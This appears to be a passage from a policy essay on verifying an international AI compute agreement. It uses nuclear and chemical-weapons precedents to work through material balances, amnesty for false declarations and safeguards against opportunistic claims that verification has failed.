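The likely cause was the waste. Managers had measured the valuable product with care, but thought the waste worth so little that they never measured it properly. Cochran's figures show how much this mattered:

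- The waste weighed 370,643 kilograms and contained on average 0.456% uranium-235, or about 1,690 kilograms. That was more than twice as much as the highly enriched product contained.
- The standard deviation of that percentage was 0.071 points, which is about 263 kilograms of uranium-235.
- Two standard deviations came to 526 kilograms, at least five times the gap.

The gap would disappear if the waste contained 0.482% instead of 0.456%. An error of that size is plausible, but 526 kilograms is enough for nearly ten bombs of the South African type, so the balance alone could not rule out a hidden stock. Cochran pointed out that better measurements of the waste might widen the gap as easily as close it.

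The inspectors made four more visits. They reviewed the records of particular periods of operation and shutdown, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to this plant. This reduced the gap substantially. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its operating history, and the estimate matched the declaration. This second check is important because it did not depend only on the waste. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's output was consistent with its input.

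By then the agency had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections. Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that the whole examination took 21 months. The gap at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved. The agency's 2010 statement was the first to include South Africa among the countries where inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

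The first year of the inquiry also shows that a material balance can miss a weapons program. In September 1992 the agency reported "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear bombs. The inventory included the uranium from the bombs, so the finding about material remained correct, but the inspectors had not established what the uranium had been for. In 1992 they had visited the Kalahari test site and seen a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. It was apparently the shed that, by Stumpf's account, South Africa had built over one of its two test shafts in 1987.

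South Africa had also destroyed most of the weapons documents in the week before the announcement. This was reasonable because bomb designs are dangerous to keep, and the inspectors advised destroying what remained. But with most of the documents gone, they had to rely on the surviving logs and on interviews. An AI agreement would face the same conflict over a dangerous secret model. Inspectors should examine such a model before anyone deletes it.

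### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea's declaration failed a different kind of test, the analysis of physical samples. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon and sent the wipes for analysis, along with samples of plutonium and waste.

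Plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, and it then starts to build up again. After t years the ratio of the two is roughly

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

which gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years, when North Korea had declared only one. The mix of plutonium in the waste also failed to match the product that North Korea had shown to the inspectors.

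The samples could show that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the inspectors wanted to examine two sites that American satellite images suggested held waste from the laboratory. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, the procedure for places a state has not declared. Its Director General had named access to such undeclared activities as a main aim of reform a few months earlier, in the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). North Korea refused the inspection and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites.

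One good source of evidence remained, the approximately 8,000 fuel rods in the reactor at Yongbyon. If North Korea had secretly replaced the original 1986 rods in 1989, the rods in the reactor would show less use than the originals would have. To check, inspectors needed to measure a few hundred rods and know where in the core each had been. In May 1994 North Korea began removing the rods without letting the inspectors set any aside, and within weeks it had mixed them up. The agency told the Security Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history this way.

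The agreement that North Korea and the United States signed that October froze the reactor and put off the question of the past, which nobody ever answered. The freeze was probably still worthwhile because it stopped further plutonium production. State A and State B might reasonably make the same choice, but only after copying any evidence that could still be lost.

Stumpf thought that special inspections easily turn into confrontations. South Africa had instead given the agency a standing invitation to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". It had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, so it had little to lose by being open. A state with a secret will not issue such an invitation. The text of an AI agreement therefore needs to include a right of access to undeclared places and a rule on how to interpret a refusal.

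### Evidence in the equipment

When records are missing or doubtful, inspectors may be able to estimate past production from the plant itself. Fetter proposed this in 1993 under the name nuclear archaeology. In a reactor that makes plutonium, some neutrons strike impurities in the permanent parts of the core, such as traces of calcium and nickel in the graphite blocks, and produce radioactive isotopes that last for thousands of years. The amount of these isotopes in a sample shows how many neutrons passed through it. From samples taken at several points, inspectors can estimate how much plutonium the reactor has ever made. Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%.

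In *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014) describe a later, better method that measures the ratios between isotopes (forms of the same element) in the graphite. Their laboratory tested it at full scale on a British power reactor in 1995–96. For graphite reactors whose design is well known, its standard error is below 2%.

If a reactor had made 500 kilograms of plutonium, 2% would be 10 kilograms, more than the 8 that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Across a national programme, gaps can be very large even when no one has cheated. Wood and colleagues report a discrepancy of 2.4 tonnes in American plutonium accounts from 1944 to 2009, 300 times the IAEA's figure. The government blames old instruments and poor record systems.

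Past uranium production is harder to reconstruct because a tonne of waste might come from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Fetter proposed measuring uranium-234, a rare form that is slightly scarcer in the waste when a plant has made bomb material. But its concentration in natural ore varies by more than 10%, about as much as it differs between the two kinds of waste. Sharp's *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* finds that the test works best when inspectors know where the original uranium came from, and that it is harder to estimate how much the plant made than what kind.

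The Yongbyon reactor also has a graphite core, and Jung and Göttsche's *Uncertainty Quantification of Plutonium Production Estimates Using the Isotope Ratio Method* uses it as one of its models for working out the method's errors. Samples from the core could still show how much plutonium the reactor has made in total, but the reactor ran again for years after 2003, so the total would no longer settle what happened before 1992.

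AI chips provide no record of past use that is as good. They age with use, but no established method can determine the number of past operations from the wear. The closest substitute is an ordinary electricity meter that adds up all the electricity that has passed through it. If both states recorded its reading on a certain date, they can calculate how much electricity a site has used since, even if State A has lost every daily log.

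### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, had them shipped out of the country by June 2014. Its inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2015, diplomats said that samples from a military research site contained traces of two nerve agents, sarin and VX, that Syria had not declared there.

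Syria then amended its declaration repeatedly over the following decade, often after inspectors had found something. By the end of 2024, the inspectors had listed 26 issues and resolved only seven. The rest might involve undeclared weapons, but the Syrian government, which could have explained them, did not want to.

That government fell on 8 December 2024. Its successor promised to cooperate, and in March 2025 OPCW inspectors visited five sites, including some that the old government had never declared. They also received documents and information about people who had worked in the programme. The old government had declared 27 sites. By spring 2025 the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100, though some may turn out to be unrelated to the programme.

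For ten years the main barrier was political, since the inspectors had good methods and a legal right to information throughout. Under an AI agreement, too, questions that inspectors can't answer are worth keeping on file, because access may improve. A new government also needs an easy way to correct its predecessor's declaration, or it may decide that hiding the old lies is safer.

### A balance for State A

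For AI there are at least four comparisons to make.

| Compare | With | A gap might mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that makers sold into State A | Chips that inspectors find, working or dead | A hidden site | Sales records omit smuggled chips |
| Electricity that the chips used | Computation that State A declared | A secret run at a known site | The same electricity can do very different amounts of work |
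| Models that State A has | Training runs that it claims | A run missing from the list | A secret model fits on a few disks in a safe |
| What staff remember | All of the above | Work that nobody wrote down | A few loyal people may have done it |

Suppose that State A had 720,000 working chips when the flaw appeared and bought another 44,000 over the 14 months. Inspectors now find 720,000 working chips and 41,000 dead ones, which leaves 3,000 missing, about 0.4% of the total. If those 3,000 were removed at the start and each has run ever since at 10^15 operations a second, they could have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The margin for smuggled chips is probably much bigger, since Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million of the world's frontier chips to an owner.

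For known sites, inspectors would balance the electricity. The figures below are invented, and assume that a busy chip draws one kilowatt.

| Item, over 14 months | Terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Electricity that the meters recorded going into the chips | 5.10 |
| Declared training runs | 2.00 |
| Answering users' requests | 2.30 |
| Research experiments | 0.50 |
| Idle chips | 0.20 |
| Unexplained | 0.10 |

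The gap is about 2%, which is as good as the best measurements of reactor graphite. But 0.10 terawatt-hours is 100 million kilowatt-hours, so it could have run chips for 100 million chip-hours:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second = 3.6 × 10^26 operations

That is 36 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and 360 times the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the accounts would have to balance to within about 0.5%. For 10^25 operations, the margin would be 0.05%, which looks unachievable.

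State B can do better by drawing up a separate balance for each site. The unexplained 0.10 terawatt-hours would be nearly 80% of what an average site used, so State A could not have hidden the whole run in one place. With a 2% error at each site, a single site could hide about 9 × 10^24 operations, the output of some 250 chips running constantly. State A would have had to spread the larger run over all 40 sites. The parts of such a run have to exchange data, so inspectors can also look for this traffic in the network records, although newer training methods need less of it.

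Errors at different sites may also cancel out. If each of 40 sites has an independent error of 2%, the error in the national total is 2% ÷ √40, or about 0.3%. Wood and colleagues make the same point about adding up several reactors. But the sites probably share their largest error, which is in the estimate of how much electricity a given job should use. If that estimate is 2% too low for every training run in the country, adding more sites won't reduce this error.

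South Africa's trouble with its waste suggests that AI companies' accounts would also be weak on abandoned experiments, failed runs and idle machines. Companies have less reason to record these than successful models and billable work, which they document well, and a cheat could pass off a secret run as any of them. Experiments and idle chips account for 0.70 terawatt-hours in the table above, so an error of only 14% in those two lines would explain the whole gap.

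The stored models can help date the work, somewhat as americium dates plutonium. A model that can answer questions about an event in June must have been trained on something written in June or later. If State A claims it finished a model before the agreement began, testing the model on later news might show that the claim is false. But State A could keep recent material out of the training data, so failing to answer such questions is only weak evidence that a model is old.

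Interviews are most useful once inspectors know from the balance where to ask. They could pick a site and a month with an unusually large gap, then ask each person on shift separately what was running. In South Africa, interviews with leading staff helped inspectors piece together the history of the weapons programme, but only after de Klerk had admitted that it existed.

### Terms for the inquiry

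The states can start using a new baseline long before they finish investigating the past. South Africa's regular inspections began in November 1991, while the inquiry into its earlier production ran until September 1993. At around day 90, State A and State B could adopt the chip count from the re-enrolment visits as the baseline for future checks, and record in writing that it does not resolve any questions about the previous 14 months.

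**Records.** South Africa could clear itself because it had kept far more records than the rules required. An AI agreement should not depend on such luck. The RAND study of secret exploits by Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws behind such exploits survive for 6.9 years on average, so a five-year retention rule would often be too short. Ten years seems a sensible minimum for job logs, bills, maintenance records and saved models. The list of chips by serial number, the meter readings and the register of training runs should be kept for as long as the agreement lasts. All of these records should cover failed and trivial work as well as valuable work.

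Storage would be cheap. One reading a minute from each of State A's 10,000 racks for ten years, at eight bytes a reading, is about 420 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. A model with a trillion parameters takes about two terabytes, so 50 saved copies from one run would need 100 terabytes, or a few thousand dollars' worth of disks. To protect its secrets, State A could keep the files itself and deposit only the hashes.

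**Amnesty.** State A may prefer to correct a false declaration before inspectors catch it. The agreement could allow this once for each flaw, within 60 days of the commission's finding that the layer has failed. State A would have to add any missing runs to its list, show the resulting models to inspectors and explain how it hid them. In return, it would face no penalty for the false declaration. The invented agreement has no cap, so State A would lose little besides its secret. If the agreement had a cap, State A would also have to lock away or delete the model.

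A state that hid a run behind forged reports must also have known about the flaw and kept quiet. If the amnesty excluded this concealment, only states that had made honest mistakes would come forward, but if it excused the concealment entirely, states would have less reason to report flaws promptly. Halving the penalty for concealment is a possible compromise. With the earlier invented numbers, a state that used the flaw and says nothing has a 30% chance of losing 170 points, an average loss of 51. If it came forward, it would certainly lose 25 points plus the value of the secret, so it will confess only if the secret is worth less than 26 points. An amnesty would therefore achieve little on its own, but if a serious inquiry raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the state would confess to any secret worth less than 60 points.

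The window should close before inspectors reveal anything they have found. Otherwise State A can wait and admit only to what the inspectors already know, much as Syria did for a decade. Later corrections should still reduce the penalty, but by less. A government that has replaced the one responsible should get a new window.

**Closing the inquiry.** Nobody can prove that a declaration is complete, so the agreement needs a standard that an honest state can meet. The commission might close the file when:

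1. inspectors have found all but an agreed number of chips, low enough that the missing ones could not have reached the threshold in the time (about 2,700 chips over 14 months for 10^26 operations, or 270 for 10^25);
2. the unexplained electricity at each site is no more than is normal for that site;
3. no sample, document or witness still contradicts the declaration without a credible explanation;
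4. inspectors have seen every place they asked to see.

The second condition requires the states to know how large a gap is normal in honest accounts. They should draw up trial balances every year while attestation still works and both can trust the result. If honest accounts usually have a gap of 2%, a 2% gap after the flaw is found is no reason for suspicion, although a state that cheated carefully could hide a violation within it. The American plutonium figures show why a stricter rule would fail, since the United States could never have met it with its own accounts.

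These conditions would probably have kept the North Korean and Syrian files open, because samples contradicted both declarations. South Africa's pilot plant would have passed after 21 months. For AI, two years looks like a reasonable limit on the active inquiry. If the accounts still do not balance by then and nothing contradicts the declaration, the inspectors should keep the past marked as unknown, end the extra checks on it, and return to routine work. They should keep the right to reopen the file if specific new evidence turns up, such as a former employee's testimony or a model that no declared run can explain.

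## False or opportunistic claims that verification has failed

The provisions so far mostly assume that a state reporting a broken layer is sincere. But the easier an agreement makes it to step back after a failure, the more a state can gain from a false claim. One notice from State B, backed by an attack that an independent laboratory has reproduced, downgrades the layer, freezes new training runs for at least 30 days and opens a reserve of about 260 visits to State A's sites. State B might want any of these for its own sake. The freeze binds both states, but it does little harm to State B if State A has a large run ready to start and State B does not. State B could use the visits to learn how a rival's laboratories work. If it wanted to train a model in secret, it could also use the discredited monitoring system as an excuse to stop reporting.

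### Three kinds of pretext

A state could invent a flaw, for instance by having its own engineers weaken the chips it sends to the laboratory. This is the easiest pretext to expose, because the neutral panel repeats the attack on chips drawn at random from the racks. But even if the attack failed on the first 20 chips, State B could still insist, until the larger test finished about two weeks later, that the panel had made a mistake.

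A real flaw leaves more room for exaggeration. Suppose the attack works and takes two days per chip. State B announces that all 720,000 of State A's chips are compromised. This is true in the sense that the attack would work on any of them, but extracting every key would take 50 benches 79 years. State A can mislead just as badly by calling the attack impractical, since a cheat needs only a small share of the keys.

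A state can also describe a real flaw accurately but use it as an excuse for something it had already decided to do. Laboratory tests cannot reveal that motive. The best clues are when the state made its decision and what conditions it sets for returning, since a state worried about forged reports should return once the reports are trustworthy. When Russia suspended New START, it asked for an end to American support for Ukraine, which repairing the inspection system could not have achieved.

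### Spying through the inspection system in Iraq

Iraq had better grounds for complaint than most. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected the country from 1991, monitored more than 300 sites with remote cameras and other recorders. Inspectors at first collected the tapes by car, but from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. In the *Washington Post*, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them, some near important points in Iraq's military communications. The antennas picked up ordinary army communications that had little to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said that the CIA had told UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, but neither of the two men who led the commission in those years. American officials had considered the risk that discovery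 would discredit arms control, and accepted it because they thought discovery unlikely.

Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM at the time, doubted the story. He told Gellman that Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. If Gellman's sources were right, letting the host examine equipment protects less than it seems to.

Iraq quickly used the reports that the US had spied on it through the UN. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* quotes an Iraqi ambassador who said they proved that his country's "grievances were justified". But the first accounts, including Lynch (1999), *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, appeared on 6 January 1999. Iraq had already barred inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Iraq had long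 complained of spying, so it may have believed the charge when it shut the inspectors out. Press reports also said the intelligence had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes that December. After the strikes, however, Iraq said it would discuss the return of monitors only once the UN had lifted its sanctions, a condition that even honest inspectors could not have met.

A Security Council panel proposed employing inspectors directly wherever possible, buying monitoring technology independently and finding a secure source of money (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). It also proposed that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should receive none in return. The Council then replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC put most staff on the UN payroll, barred them from taking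 instructions from any government, and allowed experts lent free of charge only in special circumstances. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). One drawback was that about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left and the rest had to apply for the new jobs.

The reforms did not stop the accusation. RFE/RL (2002) reported that in December 2002 Iraq's vice president called the new inspectors spies for the United States and Israel. This time he offered no evidence, and the inspections continued.

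Someone could hide an antenna just as easily in State B's meters and network taps. An AI agreement should have a neutral body buy, install and maintain such equipment, and should forbid that body to share anything beyond its findings on compliance. If someone still finds an antenna, the remedy should be to replace the equipment and its installers within days, while other inspectors stay. Otherwise one government's spying would give the other a lawful reason to end all monitoring.

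### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty ended over an alleged violation rather than a faulty instrument, but claims and motives were just as hard to separate. The United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2018 ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, outlined the evidence in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed a state to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. The statement alleged that Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, and that the tests together gave it a banned weapon.

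Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed. After Washington published the missile's name, Russia said it could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 Russia showed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign officers. American and other NATO officials stayed away. The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) notes that the briefing did not directly answer the charge about the two kinds of test. Pavel Podvig, in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), gave Russia more credit. A Russian general had stated that no land-based missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, other than intercontinental missiles, had exceeded the treaty's limit. Podvig argued that the United States should either say this was false or explain why it did not matter, but he did not expect it to do so.

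Russia, in turn, claimed that the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, at which Russia reportedly offered to demonstrate its missile if the United States demonstrated that the launchers were harmless. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, had suggested a year earlier that Russia exhibit the missile (Pifer 2018, *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*). The United States refused Russia's offer, saying that inspecting a missile could not show how far it flew and that only destroying Russia's missiles and their launchers would be enough. That objection is reasonable, but an exchange might have settled the question about the American launchers.

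The American accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty was probably not a pretext, because the Obama administration first made it publicly in 2014, when it wanted to keep the treaty. But when Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and was building the kind of missiles it banned. Russia could not have resolved that complaint by destroying every 9M729 missile. It seems that Russia had violated the treaty and that the Trump administration also wanted to leave it for other reasons.

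The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia's deputy foreign minister, quoted by UPI (2019), called this the clearest confirmation that Washington had long been preparing to leave. The test is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because Washington had openly announced in December 2017 that it was researching such missiles, as the treaty permitted. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that officials had announced the test in March 2019. The choice of launcher is more awkward for Washington. According to Jane's, the test used an Mk 41, which showed that this type could fire a cruise missile from land, though not that the launchers in Romania could do so as installed.

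### How doubt becomes proof

Claims that verification has failed are often made to a government's own legislature, where the argument is about whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Amorim's panel called the extent of acceptable uncertainty "a policy judgement". Nancy Gallagher made a similar case about nuclear testing in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Daley applies her argument to AI and reads the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections in the same way. He also says some politicians use real doubts strategically.

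Daley's example is decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 American scientists fired a small device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A 5-kiloton test could therefore look like one of about 70 tonnes. But by a common rule of thumb, full muffling in salt requires a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. For 5 kilotons, the cavity would be about 85 metres across, and the cheating state would have to dig it in secret at great depth. Opponents of a test ban emphasised how much a cavity could weaken the signal, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of digging one and the risk of getting caught.

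The same could happen with a broken chip. Suppose successful cheating requires a hidden site, stolen keys, power meters that miss the change, and staff who keep quiet, and each has a 20% chance. Examining the chip won't show whether these are independent. A supporter who assumes they are will put the chance of all four at 0.16% and call the agreement safe, while an opponent who assumes a determined state would arrange all four together will put it closer to 20% and call the agreement worthless.

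Daley warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", but he expects that some challenges will expose real defects. He suggests testing the doubts with pre-agreed assumptions about the attacker, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A jointly trusted panel would handle tests too sensitive to publish and release only its conclusions. He concedes that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel. As a simpler test, any legislator could ask the person demanding more verification what result would satisfy them.

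### What a way out should cost

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models governments that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Sometimes one of them faces unexpected pressure to protect an industry, and outsiders cannot see how strong the pressure is. Without an escape clause, it may break the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. With one, it can raise barriers for a while, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause whenever it suits them, and if it is too large, they cheat instead.

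Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of more than 200 agreements and argued that states build flexibility into agreements to suit the problems they face, including uncertainty about the future. Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), argued that easy exit encourages states to join and to promise more, but also invites opportunism and gives a state that threatens to leave more influence over the others.

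In symbols, let N be what stepping back is worth to a state with a real need, O what it is worth to an opportunist, and k the cost of using the clause. The clause works as intended if

O < k < N

In trade, the government under the most pressure usually gains most from relief, so N can exceed O. That may not hold for AI, because a state about to train an important model in secret could gain more from a lapse in monitoring than an honest state gains from protecting itself. The numbers below are invented and use the same scale as before, where 100 points is the harm from a large secret run.

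| What the clause allows for 30 days | Worth to an honest state (N) | Worth to an opportunist (O) | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending declarations and any cap | 25 | 60 | None |
| Demanding other evidence in place of signatures | 20 | 5 | Between 5 and 20 |

If the clause allows a state to end its declarations, any burden heavy enough to stop an opportunistic state from invoking it would also stop an honest one. Drafters should therefore limit which obligations the clause releases a state from before they debate how hard it should be to invoke.

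Trade rules also show how weak the penalty for an unjustified claim can be in practice. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on safeguards, a country may raise barriers against a surge of imports, and exporters generally may not retaliate for three years if imports have risen in absolute terms. The United States used these rules to put tariffs on steel in March 2002. The organisation's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the United States removed them in December. It owed nothing for the 21 months they were in force. A country that wrongly suspended its commitments under an AI agreement for that long would have more than enough time for a large training run.

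### Safeguards, and what they do to an honest claimant

A neutral panel that reviews the evidence can expose an invented flaw and determine how serious an exaggerated one really is. To deter false claims, the agreement could also require a claimant to deposit something of value, which it would forfeit if the panel did not confirm the flaw. Suppose the panel confirms 95% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of invented ones. With a deposit worth 70 points, a state that invented a flaw would lose 63 on average, enough to outweigh a gain of 60, while a state that knew the flaw was real would lose only 3.5. But the deposit would do little to deter a state that used a real flaw as a pretext, since it would also lose only 3.5 on average. And an honest state that was only 60% sure its engineers had found a real flaw would expect to lose about 27 points, so it might not report a flaw that the other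 side needs to know about.

It would be better to penalise only proven fabrication, such as doctored chips, and to let the panel return "not confirmed" without blame. The panel should also ask only whether the flaw exists, not how a state discovered it. The United States complained that Russia kept demanding evidence on the 9M729 to learn how American intelligence had found the missile. If a spy tells State B that State A is extracting keys, State B's engineers can reproduce the attack and submit it without revealing the spy.

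**Duties that continue.** This safeguard makes all three pretexts less useful because the claimant escapes few of its duties. The burden falls on an honest State B, which must keep declaring its own runs to a rival that may be forging reports. If the agreement only requires declarations, State B gives up information it had already agreed to share. Under a cap the burden is much heavier, since State B would stay below the limit while State A might not. An honest state might accept that for 30 or 90 days but is unlikely to accept it for a year.

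**Extra access to the claimant's own sites.** Suppose a state that invokes the clause must accept two extra random visits a day across its 40 sites, even if only the other side's chips have the flaw. If inspectors can recognise a secret run when they visit the site, they have about a 50% chance of catching one that lasts 14 days. A state that would lose 120 points if exposed then expects to lose 60, which again cancels the gain from a secret run. An honest state loses only time and some privacy. Of the five safeguards, this comes closest to the burden that escape clause theory calls for, because it falls mainly on a state with something to hide. It also works when a state uses a real flaw as cover, which the panel cannot expose.

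The visits would not reach hidden sites or restrain a state that intends to break the agreement openly. They could also badly hurt an honest claimant, since State A might exploit them as the Americans exploited UNSCOM's relays, and a smaller state with much to protect might decide not to report a flaw. The neutral body, where one exists, should therefore conduct the visits, and they should end as soon as the panel confirms the flaw. But this would also release a state using a real flaw as cover, so perhaps a few visits should continue until the suspended duties resume.

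**Automatic expiry.** If suspended duties return automatically after 30 days, a temporary excuse can't become a permanent exit. The excuse would still be useful to a dishonest claimant, because an average site in the example could do about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in that time. An honest claimant could face the duties again while the layer is still broken, but the earlier split between duties deals with most of this problem, since the duty to rely on signatures returns only after a repair.

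**Limits on repeated claims.** After a country stops protecting a product, the trade agreement makes it wait as long as the protection lasted, and at least two years, before protecting that product again. A fixed wait would work badly for chips. If genuine flaws appeared at random, on average once every two years, there would be a 63% chance that another appeared during a two-year wait, and the state that found it would have no remedy. The chance may well be higher, because a published attack draws other researchers to the same design.

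A better rule would count only claims in which the panel found fabrication. After such a finding, the state would lose the automatic downgrade for two years and would have to convince the panel before getting one. Variants of a single attack should count as one flaw. Otherwise, a state could divide a real weakness into several notices and claim 30 days for each. The panel will sometimes misjudge whether an attack is a variant, and a state facing a new attack may have to wait a couple of weeks for the tests that show it is new.
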